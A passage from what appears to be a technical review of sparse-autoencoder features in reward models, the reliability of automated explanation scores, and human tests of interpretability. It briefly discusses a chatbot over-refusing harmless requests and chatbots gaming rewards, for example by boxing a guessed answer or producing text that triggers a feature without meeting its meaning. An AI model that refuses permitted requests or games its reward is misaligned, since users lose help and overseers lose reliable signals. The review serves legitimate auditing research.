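Only the features damaged safety without damaging chat. They also helped clean the data, as removing the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%. As a group, the features therefore identify the comparisons that teach the model about safety. One or two of the 32 features could be misnamed without changing these results much.

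*IR³* reports the largest change in behaviour. The researchers retrained an overcautious chatbot with a penalty on the flagged features. Its refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its rate of appropriate refusals rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the flagged features contribute to the excessive refusals. But the researchers selected the features by the statistic H, not by name, so the retraining would have worked just as well if the features had no names.

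Benchmark accuracy is even weaker evidence that features are meaningful to people. SparseRM's accuracy on three data sets was 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% with its selected directions, and 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% with random ones. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3, so readable features need not make a reward model less accurate. Replacing SARM's trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer lowered its score to 68.4, which was still higher than the scores of some conventional reward models.

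### When "good reasoning" means a finished answer

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how easily a feature can seem to track something important. They started with solutions that a language model wrote during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labelled 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed these solutions.

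The silhouette score is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separated ones. With all 16,384 features, the score for the two groups of solutions was 0.005. With only the features that best distinguished the groups, it was 0.79, and the plotted solutions formed clean clusters. Because these features were selected for distinguishing the groups, the clusters are weak evidence that the features represent "good reasoning".

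To find out what the separation measured, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell the groups apart without using the autoencoder. The table gives the classifiers' AUC scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases in the full text | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer-formatting cues | 0.83 |
| Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer | 0.70 |
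| Length only | 0.60 |

The classifier in the third row uses no information about the reasoning itself, only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section has an end marker, and whether it puts a final answer in a box. Boxed answers appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, a difference that alone gives an AUC of 0.65. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether the solution was complete and well formed, rather than how well it was reasoned.

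In a second control, an existing autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all, even after the researchers selected its 50 most discriminating features. The clean clusters and their score of 0.79 therefore reflect training on these particular solutions and then picking the features that happened to divide them. This control cannot show whether filtering by reward mattered, because any autoencoder trained on similar mathematical solutions might behave the same way.

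Completeness may not be the whole explanation. The AUC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20, and all the results come from single runs. Removing the formatting cues from the text hardly reduced the word-based classifier's accuracy, so the groups must also differ in other ways. Even so, this evidence does not show that the features measure reasoning. The researchers named two of them based on the tokens that activated them most, one as symbolic mathematics and the other as procedural language such as "think" and "remember". Both names could be accurate even if neither feature is related to the quality of the reasoning.

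This autoencoder was not part of a reward model, but SAFER and SparseRM also select features by contrasting preferred and rejected answers, so they could make the same mistake. SARM's published examples may include a case of it. Two of the three passages for the "Calculations and programming" feature end with a boxed answer, and the feature has a positive weight. If the feature responds to the box, a chatbot could raise its reward by boxing a guess.

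A developer could check whether a feature tracks sound reasoning or completeness by comparing correct and incorrect solutions that are all complete, have boxed answers and are of similar length. A feature that tracks sound reasoning should be more active in the correct solutions, while one that tracks completeness should be about equally active in both.

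## How far automated explanation scores can be trusted

Someone reading a reward built from sparse-autoencoder features depends on short descriptions written by a language model. The usual check is an automated explanation score, which measures how well a second language model can predict where a feature is active from its description. Average scores of 0.8 or 0.9 are common. But simple rules that ignore the description can score just as high, and a feature with an excellent description can still fail to activate on cases that the description covers.

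### How a description gets its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure for single neurons, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied it to sparse autoencoders. Their version has three steps:

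1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens highlighted, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description and some new excerpts to another language model, the scorer, and compare its predictions with the feature's real activity.

The third step has several variants. In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activity a and the predicted activity p over all tokens, where ā and p̄ are the averages:

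r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²).

In detection, the scorer sees a whole excerpt and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer answers whether those tokens fit the description. Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers often summarise as

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "yes" answers on active excerpts + share of "no" answers on inactive excerpts).

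Random guessing scores 0.5 on detection and fuzzing. Both methods are popular because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $600 to $700 with either method, and $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation.

The result depends heavily on which inactive excerpts the scorer is given. EleutherAI, the research group behind this version of the procedure, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", which could be described too broadly as "the word 'stop'". If the inactive excerpts are random text without that word, the scorer can classify every excerpt correctly, and the balanced accuracy is 1. If they all contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop", the scorer answers "yes" every time, and the balanced accuracy is 0.5. Similarly, a reward feature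 that is active only when a chatbot refuses a harmless request could be described as "refusals" and still score perfectly against random text. If its weight were negative, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the reward discourages all refusals.

Scores also depend on which active excerpts are tested. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a feature's strongest activations were concise and specific but did not fit its weaker ones. A test that uses only strong activations misses this problem, even though weak activations also contribute to a reward. They also expect 32-token excerpts to be too short for features that depend on a longer stretch of text, which presumably include a feature for the overall quality of an answer.

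All three variants test when a feature is active, not what it does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates claims about which inputs activate a neuron from claims about its causal role. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a language model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fit the inputs that activated it. This omission matters less for reward models like SARM, where the weights already show how each feature affects the reward.

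### High scores without reading the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined whether a rule that ignores both the description and the text could do well on these tests. The main experiment used 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. A typical run has twenty active excerpts and five inactive ones.

The software that builds these runs marks tokens differently in active and inactive excerpts. In an active excerpt, it marks every token whose activity is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum. An inactive excerpt has no activity, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the active excerpts, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens, so inactive excerpts get more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active excerpts.

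Chen's rule counts the marks and answers "no" whenever the count equals the fixed number for inactive excerpts. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 on the same runs for the language models that read the descriptions. The rule has an unfair advantage because it is given the fixed number. A version that inferred the number from the marks in each run still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of 27 runs from another model, Gemma, the comparison was inconclusive.

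Simulation data contain a similar cue. Neuronpedia's excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the active ones, activity peaks at the middle token. A rule that predicts activity only at that token had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activity.

The fact that a rule can exploit these cues does not show that the language models did. To check, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing excerpts so that active and inactive ones had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score dropped to 0.499, which is chance, while the score of a Llama model that had produced many of the original results changed by only 0.001. This model, at least, was not relying on the number of marks. There is some evidence that the position of the marks influenced another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, though such excerpts may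 also be harder to judge.

Chen then tested descriptions on ordinary web text, cutting excerpts at random positions so that the peak could be anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed options instead of writing text. Across 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it saw the right description, and 0.013 when it saw another feature's. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain some real information about the features, but a correlation of 0.331 means that the predictions account for only about 11% of the variation in activity from token to token. Someone who estimated a feature's contribution to a reward from its name alone might do about as badly, although these features came from a small language model, not a reward model.

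Chen's results concern the level of the scores and do not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on the web text ranked the 49 features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Removing the cues from the marks also barely changed a published gap between two autoencoders. However, Chen's test for distorted rankings was weak. When Chen added a position cue to half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

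A fuzzing score of 0.84 beside a reward feature's name is therefore weak evidence that the name is accurate. The score is informative only when compared with the score of a rule that ignores the name.

### Random features with good descriptions

Two other studies asked whether high scores show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models cannot produce sensible text, yet the fuzzing scores for features from the largest one, with 6.9 billion parameters, overlapped with those from the trained model. The gap was wider for smaller models. As a control, they fed the trained model noise in place of its usual representation of each token, and the scores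 fell almost to chance.

The descriptions of the random models' features may well be accurate. A random network still processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues found that each feature's activity in the random models was mostly concentrated on one or a few tokens, while in the trained models it was spread more widely in later layers. The fuzzing score does not reflect this difference. A reward feature that is active on the word "sorry" and described as "apologies" could score very well, even though a chatbot could earn its reward by inserting the word anywhere.

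In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. For each of 200 features per autoencoder, GPT-4o mini wrote a description and then used it to judge whether the feature was active in 100 excerpts, half of which activated it. A normally trained autoencoder scored 0.90 on average, and one whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.88. The researchers conclude that current metrics cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, though they present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of autoencoders in general.

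Training could still change the "close to random" directions considerably. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a component of up to 0.6 in a learned direction. More importantly, only the decoder was restricted, and descriptions are about when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values and trained the rest of the autoencoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The explanation score therefore does detect random activation patterns, but it provides little information about the decoder's directions. Those directions matter to a reader because they determine each feature's weight when a method splits an existing reward into contributions.

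An experiment in the same paper, on artificial data with 3,200 known features, shows how much an autoencoder can miss. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. If a reward model behaves similarly, the list of named features could omit rare considerations that affect its scores.

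### Scores that change from run to run

Even a valid score is of little use if it changes every time somebody calculates it. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

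ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature across runs).

The ICC is 1 when each feature gets the same score in every run, and near 0 when the scores from one run barely predict which features will score well in the next. The table gives the results for Apertus-8B, the larger model.

| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
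| Collection of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of active excerpts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the same description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying because the random draw isn't supposed to matter. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets would. A developer who showed users only the best-described features of a reward would show them a different selection after each draw. Fuzzing is the only score in the table that changes substantially when the description is reworded, so a low fuzzing score may be due to the phrasing.

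Differences in scores between text collections are harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on computer code than on Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

Together, these choices explained more of the variation in every score than the type of autoencoder did, for both models. On Apertus-8B, the type of autoencoder accounted for at most 11% of the variation. These estimates are approximate because they come from one layer of each model, a single scorer, and 100 to 267 features per condition.

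Scores averaged over many features are much steadier than scores for individual features. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, while individual features' scores rose and fell. The average therefore gives researchers a fairly repeatable number for comparing whole autoencoders, but it is little help to someone reading a reward, who relies on the names of particular features.

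### Comparing autoencoders with SAEBench

Developers who want readable reward features also have to choose an autoencoder, and many use SAEBench, the standard set of tests for this purpose. It includes an automated explanation score along with several tests that need no descriptions. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its metrics in three ways:

1. Run each metric five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The results should barely change.
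2. Build artificial data from 16,384 known features, train 35 autoencoders on it, and check whether the metric gives higher scores to those that recovered the features better.
3. Save copies of autoencoders during training. The metric should improve as training goes on, and should tell different autoencoders apart.

Two metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), failed more than one of these tests. For TPP, researchers train a classifier for each of several categories, such as professions. They switch off the features most important to one classifier and check whether the others still work. For SCR, they train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. They switch off the features linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

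At its standard setting, TPP had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the researchers switched off 500 features at a time, scores on both metrics fell during training, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Someone editing a reward wants to remove one consideration without disturbing the rest. Both metrics imitate that kind of edit, but these failures make a high score on either one poor evidence that the edit will work.

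Chanin also checked whether the metrics agree on which autoencoder is best. For four very different autoencoders, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For four variants of one design, it was 0.08, so the rankings were almost unrelated. A developer choosing between similar autoencoders could justify nearly any choice by picking a metric that favored it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar lack of agreement among interpretability metrics for autoencoders trained on image models.

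The automated explanation score did well on the repetition test, averaging 0.839 over five runs with a standard deviation of only 0.004, even though each run drew a new sample of features. However, Chanin could not check the score against known features, because artificial features have no meaning that a language model could describe. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets to test whether one or a few features are enough to classify text by topic, language and similar properties.

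### Features that miss cases

Explanation scores use excerpts from existing text, so they can overlook gaps in a feature's coverage. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for these gaps by showing a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature and asking it to write ten new ones like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new excerpts that activate the feature. The language model never sees a description of the feature, so a vague description cannot cause low sensitivity.

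In an autoencoder with about a million features, most of the features tested did well. Among 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new excerpts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Serious gaps are therefore uncommon among well-described features, but a reward with thousands of features would have many. The true share could be higher because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, together about four-fifths of their sample.

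People who compared the new excerpts with real ones, without knowing which were which, confirmed that the problem lay with the features. They judged as indistinguishable from a feature's real examples 79% of the excerpts that had failed to activate it, compared with 83% of those that did.

In early trials, adding a description to the instructions made the new excerpts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues believe this is because automated descriptions are sometimes too general. A person who has only the description may therefore expect the feature to activate in even more cases where it does not.

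Suppose a reward feature described as "harmful requests" has a weight of −2 and an activity of 3 whenever it responds, so it lowers the reward by 6. If its sensitivity is 0.5, it does not penalize half of the harmful requests that resemble its examples. An auditor reading the list of features would not notice this, because the name and weight both look right. Another feature may supply the missing penalty. This can happen through feature absorption, where a general feature such as "mathematics" stays inactive on some text because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active instead. The reward as a whole could then be fine, but an auditor would have to find both features to know.

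Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. Larger autoencoders also tend to have more specific features that are easier to describe, so a developer who chose one for its explanation scores could end up with less sensitive features.

### Controls that make a score informative

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if it passes two comparisons. Let S be the best score that any simple rule achieves on the same excerpts without using the description or the text. The conditions are

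score with the real description > S, and score with a shuffled description ≤ S.

The Neuronpedia fuzzing runs fail the first condition because 0.838 is below 0.969. Chen recommends removing the cues by cutting excerpts at random positions and marking inactive excerpts in the same pattern as active ones.

A description taken from a random feature is a weak control because it is usually about something unrelated. A harder control for reward features would be the description of a similar feature. If "polite refusals" predicts a feature's activity as well as "refusals of dangerous requests" does, the score gives no reason to prefer either description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) makes the inactive excerpts harder in the same way, by pairing each active text with one that is similar in meaning but leaves the feature inactive.

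Van der Ben and colleagues suggest checking whether a score is stable by repeating the calculation with several random draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the best features from different draws overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. Another test is to retrain the autoencoder. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing them damaged a language model. In the models most affected by massive activations, about 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart after retraining, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. They traced this to a single direction that dominates the activity of these models, and removing it before training made most of the top features reappear. Without such a correction, a developer who names only the most influential features may be naming ones that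 would not reappear if the autoencoder were retrained.

A low explanation score can mean that the description is poor or that the feature has no recognisable pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test the feature without a description. The evaluator sees five excerpts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that does not. If that is easy but the explanation score is low, the feature has a recognisable pattern and needs a better description.

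*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps experts tell whether a problem lies in a feature's description or in the feature itself. Rewriting is enough when a description leaves out a pattern in the wording or context, but it can't help when a feature is active on unrelated text or splits a concept arbitrarily with another feature. The paper suggests filtering out these noisy features before later analysis. In a reward model, this would only hide the problem, because the filtered features would keep their weight in the reward.

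Finally, the test text should resemble what the reward model judges. Most of the studies above used short excerpts of general text. For a model like SARM, what matters is a feature's activity at the end of a complete answer, so a more useful test would show the scorer whole prompts and answers and ask it to predict that activity. Some answers should come from a chatbot already trained on the reward, because it may have learned to produce text that activates a feature without fitting the feature's name.

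## Do the scores predict human understanding?

Developers who rely on disentanglement scores assume that people will understand features that match the factors. Ross and colleagues tested this assumption by calculating DCI and MIG for several small networks and asking people to use the networks' features. People performed better with higher-scoring networks in one task but not in another. Studies of topic models have similarly found that the relationship between scores and human performance depends on the task.

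### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

In the main task, called interactive reconstruction, a participant sees a starting picture and a target picture. Each feature has a slider, and moving it immediately redraws the starting picture. The screen shows how closely the two pictures match. The participant solves the question by reaching a 90% match, and can skip it after about 30 seconds.

Ross and colleagues used two synthetic data sets. The pictures in dSprites vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines consists of the line-plus-wave curves described earlier. For each data set, participants worked with five features from an autoencoder, five from a variational autoencoder (VAE) and the five true factors. The researchers divided 90 online participants between two data sets and three tasks, so only 15 people used the sliders on each data set. Each person answered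 five questions with every set of features.

| Data set | Features | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
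| Sinelines | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both data sets, DCI and MIG rank the features in the same order as the share of questions solved. The difference between the autoencoder and the true factors is significant on both data sets at the researchers' threshold of 0.00011, which is strict because they ran 435 tests. The VAE's differences from the other two are less certain, with p-values between 0.0009 and 0.006.

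Three graduate students also did some of the tasks while thinking aloud. With the true factors of dSprites, one of them worked out during the first question what all five sliders did. Another quickly found the VAE's sliders for a curve's slope and vertical position, but struggled with what they called "squiggliness". The mutual information between features and factors showed the same pattern. The VAE had separated the straight line from the wave, but not the wave's own factors from each other. This agreement on individual features is stronger evidence for the scores than the ranking of three models.

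A participant could also solve questions without understanding the features, by moving each slider until the match stopped improving. Several people did this with the autoencoder. The method works better with separate features because adjusting one doesn't undo the others, so part of the advantage in the table may come from easier searching. Ross and colleagues considered a related explanation, that some networks can produce fewer pictures and so leave people less to search through. They point out that the true factors of Sinelines gave the best results even though they can produce every curve in the data. This doesn't rule out easier searching with separate features, but the think-aloud comments and signs of learning suggest that understanding also helped. Over successive questions, performance improved most consistently with the true factors and sometimes declined with the autoencoder.

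A user setting the weights of a reward has no display showing how close they are to the reward they want. They can't use such feedback to search for the right weights, so they depend more on understanding the features.

### What a given score is worth

Ross and colleagues designed the experiment to test the slider task, not the disentanglement scores. They assumed that the true factors were easier to understand than the autoencoder's features, used DCI and MIG to support that assumption, and checked whether the task detected the difference, so they chose models that differed widely. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a score that ranked them at random would match the human ranking on one data set a sixth of the time.

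The results also suggest that the same increase in score goes with a larger gain in understanding when scores are low. From the autoencoder to the VAE, the share of questions solved rose by about 14 percentage points on dSprites and 15 on Sinelines for each additional 0.1 of DCI. From the VAE to the true factors, it rose by only 4 and 3 points. On dSprites, MIG rose by just 0.06 from the autoencoder to the VAE, while the share of questions solved more than tripled. The experiment gives developers little indication of how much users would notice the difference between scores of 0.5 and 0.6.

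The two VAEs have the same DCI score, 0.40, but participants gave them average difficulty ratings of 6.2 and 4.1. Different people rated them on different data, so this comparison is rough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the ratings differed because the VAEs mixed different factors. The Sinelines VAE had separate features for slope and vertical position. The dSprites VAE separated position and size from shape and rotation, but two of its sliders each moved the shape diagonally. An average DCI score does not distinguish these cases, though scores for each feature and factor could.

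Other measures of performance did not consistently improve with DCI. On dSprites, participants accumulated slightly more error with the VAE than with the autoencoder (60 thousand versus 56 thousand). On Sinelines, they took an average of 53 seconds per question with the VAE and 70 with the true factors. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the claim that a higher score improves every aspect of performance. Even with features that scored perfectly, participants failed to solve a quarter of the dSprites questions.

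Not every disentanglement score predicts human understanding well. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) describes networks with almost perfect BetaVAE scores on pictures of simple shapes. When the researchers looked at how the pictures changed with each feature, they judged that the networks had generally learned only two of the five factors well, and that even those might be mixed.

Studies without human participants are harder to interpret. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) reports that disentanglement and interpretability are positively correlated in systems that recommend products or films. But it measures interpretability with feature attribution, a set of methods for calculating how much each input contributes to an output. The result shows that two automated measures are correlated, but not whether users would understand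 the features.

### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues also ran the slider task on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. MNIST has no list of true factors, so they could not calculate DCI or MIG. Instead, they compared methods that researchers widely believed to produce more or less interpretable features. They assigned 15 of the 105 online participants to each of seven networks and required a 75% match.

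| Network, with five features | Questions solved | Difficulty, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

InfoGAN and the β-TCVAE learn disentangled features without labels. The last network had learned from labels for the digit in each picture, so participants could choose the digit with a button and then adjust its style with sliders.

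The researchers conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make features easier to understand on real data. Their evidence is stronger for adding labels than for disentangling without them. The network with labels clearly beat the autoencoder on accumulated error, and its advantage in questions solved narrowly missed the study's significance threshold (p = 0.0006). For the unlabelled β-TCVAE, a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives p ≈ 0.01 for its advantage over the autoencoder in questions solved, which is far from meeting that threshold.

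The table may understate how badly people did with the worst networks, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions. They kept 88% of participants who used a ten-feature version of the labelled network, but only 42% of those who used a ten-feature autoencoder. Some of the excluded people had simply not noticed that they could click the digit buttons.

Ten students also tried three of the networks while thinking aloud, half of the students with five features and half with ten. On a scale from 1 to 5, those with five features rated their understanding of the labelled network at 3.6 and of the autoencoder at 1.4. With ten features, the rating for the labelled network fell to 2.4. However, the online participants solved almost the same share of questions with that network, 73% with five features and 71% with ten. Apparently, people can use a set of features successfully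 without feeling that they understand it.

The students could also type names for the sliders. For one slider of the labelled network, they independently chose roughly similar names: "Rotation", "rotate" and "LR Skew". For another, they chose "up", "Widthish" and "paint white". One participant felt able to follow what some of the β-TCVAE's sliders did, but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it". Someone who can experiment with a feature like this might be able to use it, but a reader would learn little about it from a written list of reward features.

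### Guessing one feature's value

For comparison, Ross and colleagues asked other participants to guess whether a feature was low, medium or high. One version of the task showed a group of example pictures for each level, and the other showed rows of pictures in which the feature gradually increased. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Data set and task | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
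|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, sliders | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| dSprites, guessing from groups | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| dSprites, guessing from rows | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| Sinelines, sliders | 34% | 63% | 83% |
| Sinelines, guessing from groups | 81% | 67% | 65% |

The choice of task can change which representation does better, as it does on Sinelines. On dSprites, the VAE does as well as the true factors or better in the guessing task. None of the differences in the guessing task meets the strict threshold, so the safest conclusion is that this task didn't reliably separate the representations. Participants' confidence didn't separate them either. On Sinelines, it averaged between 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5 for all three.

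Participants could answer by comparing pictures, without working out what the feature meant. One student first formed hypotheses about each feature but found them irrelevant to the answers. Another described relying on "blind trust" in visual matching. The autoencoder's repetitive curves made this matching especially easy.

Some of the true factors were hard to see. Accuracy was close to 100% for shape, size and slope, but close to chance for the rotation of a shape and the phase of a wave. A wave's amplitude is hard to judge when its frequency is low, because a small piece of a wide wave looks like a slope. Its frequency is hard to judge when the amplitude is low, because the curve is nearly straight. Layout also affected accuracy. In the rows of dSprites pictures, people were almost always right about vertical position but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the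 same direction as the row.

Ross and colleagues treat these problems as faults of the guessing task. This is fair for the repetitive examples and the confusing rows, which come more from the display than from the features. But the rotation problem would also affect a reward, because any weight on a feature that jumps from 360 degrees to 0 would reward nearly identical orientations very differently. The guessing task exposes this problem, while DCI and MIG give the feature a perfect score.

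The slider task also requires a network that can turn feature values back into pictures. Most reward features only turn a situation or an answer into a number. A developer could show people a chatbot's answer and ask whether a feature is high, but usually couldn't offer a slider that rewrites the answer by changing that feature alone. The clearest evidence for DCI and MIG therefore comes from a task that is hard to run on many rewards. Ross and colleagues also warn that people may not be able to track a hundred features at once, and sparse autoencoders usually have thousands.

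### The same problem with topic models

Researchers who study topic models have compared automated scores with human judgements for longer. A topic model produces topics from a collection of documents, and each topic is a list of words ranked by probability. Topics resemble unlabelled reward features because a person has to decide what the top words have in common.

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced a test called word intrusion. A person sees a topic's five most probable words and one word from elsewhere, in random order, and has to pick out the intruder. This should be easy if the topic makes sense. The researchers tested three kinds of model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles, with eight people answering each question.

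At the time, researchers usually judged a topic model by the probability it gave to new documents. People tended to find fewer of the intruders as this probability rose, and they found the fewest with the kind of model that generally scored highest. A second test, in which people looked for the topic that did not belong to a document, also gave no sign that better prediction produced clearer topics. Developers who select a reward model only for its accuracy in predicting preferences could likewise end up with features that are harder for people to understand.

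The field then adopted coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large body of text. These scores correlated with human judgements of the models then in use. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that claimed better coherence for newer models based on neural networks. None of those papers had tested the topics on people.

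Hoyle and colleagues then ran such tests with at least 15 people per topic. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on the standard coherence score. People found intruders more easily in that model's topics, but they rated the words in an older model's topics as more closely related. Across topics, the correlation between coherence and human scores was at most 0.48. In simulated comparisons between models, about a fifth of the differences that were significant by the best of the coherence scores did not appear in the human results.

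Unfamiliar vocabulary was part of the explanation. Participants knew the words in over 90% of cases for two of the models, but in only 70% for the neural model with the highest coherence. Its topics included lists of naval terms that belong together but mean little to most readers. Similarly, a reward feature might track a specialist's concept precisely and still be useless to the person choosing its weight.

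Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues found in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) that two human tests can also disagree with each other. They trained six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles about the philosophy of science and recruited ten philosophy students. Five did the word intrusion test. The other five saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or a mixture of two similar ones.

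| Model | Coherence | Intruders found | Score for recognising mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80 (highest) | 69% (lowest) | 0.80 (highest) |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62 (second lowest) | 90% (highest) | among the lower scores |

Students could tell Top2Vec's topics apart, but the words within a topic did not seem to belong together especially well. BERTopic's topics made more sense individually but were harder to tell apart. These results are quite uncertain, and agreement between students on the mixing test was only fair. The choice of intruders also made the test harder for some models, although correcting for this did not change the ranking of the six methods.

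Reward features need to be both coherent and distinct. A person can't name a feature whose examples have nothing in common, and can't choose between two features that seem to mean the same thing, like the 101 sparse-autoencoder features that share the label "plural nouns". Using a language model to judge features may not solve the problem, since *ProxAnn* (2025) reports that newer coherence scores based on language models also lack a clear relationship to how people use and judge topics.

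### People and sparse-autoencoder features

Before 2025, most human tests of individual features used image networks. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) applied this test to nine networks, with 30 people judging each feature, and found that larger scale alone did not make features more interpretable. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) checks an automated score against the share of people who choose correctly.

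Paulo and Belrose adapted the intruder test to sparse autoencoders, using excerpts of text instead of words. They took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Overall accuracy rose to 78% when the excerpts came from the feature's strongest activations, so people who see only strong examples will probably overestimate how well they understand a feature.

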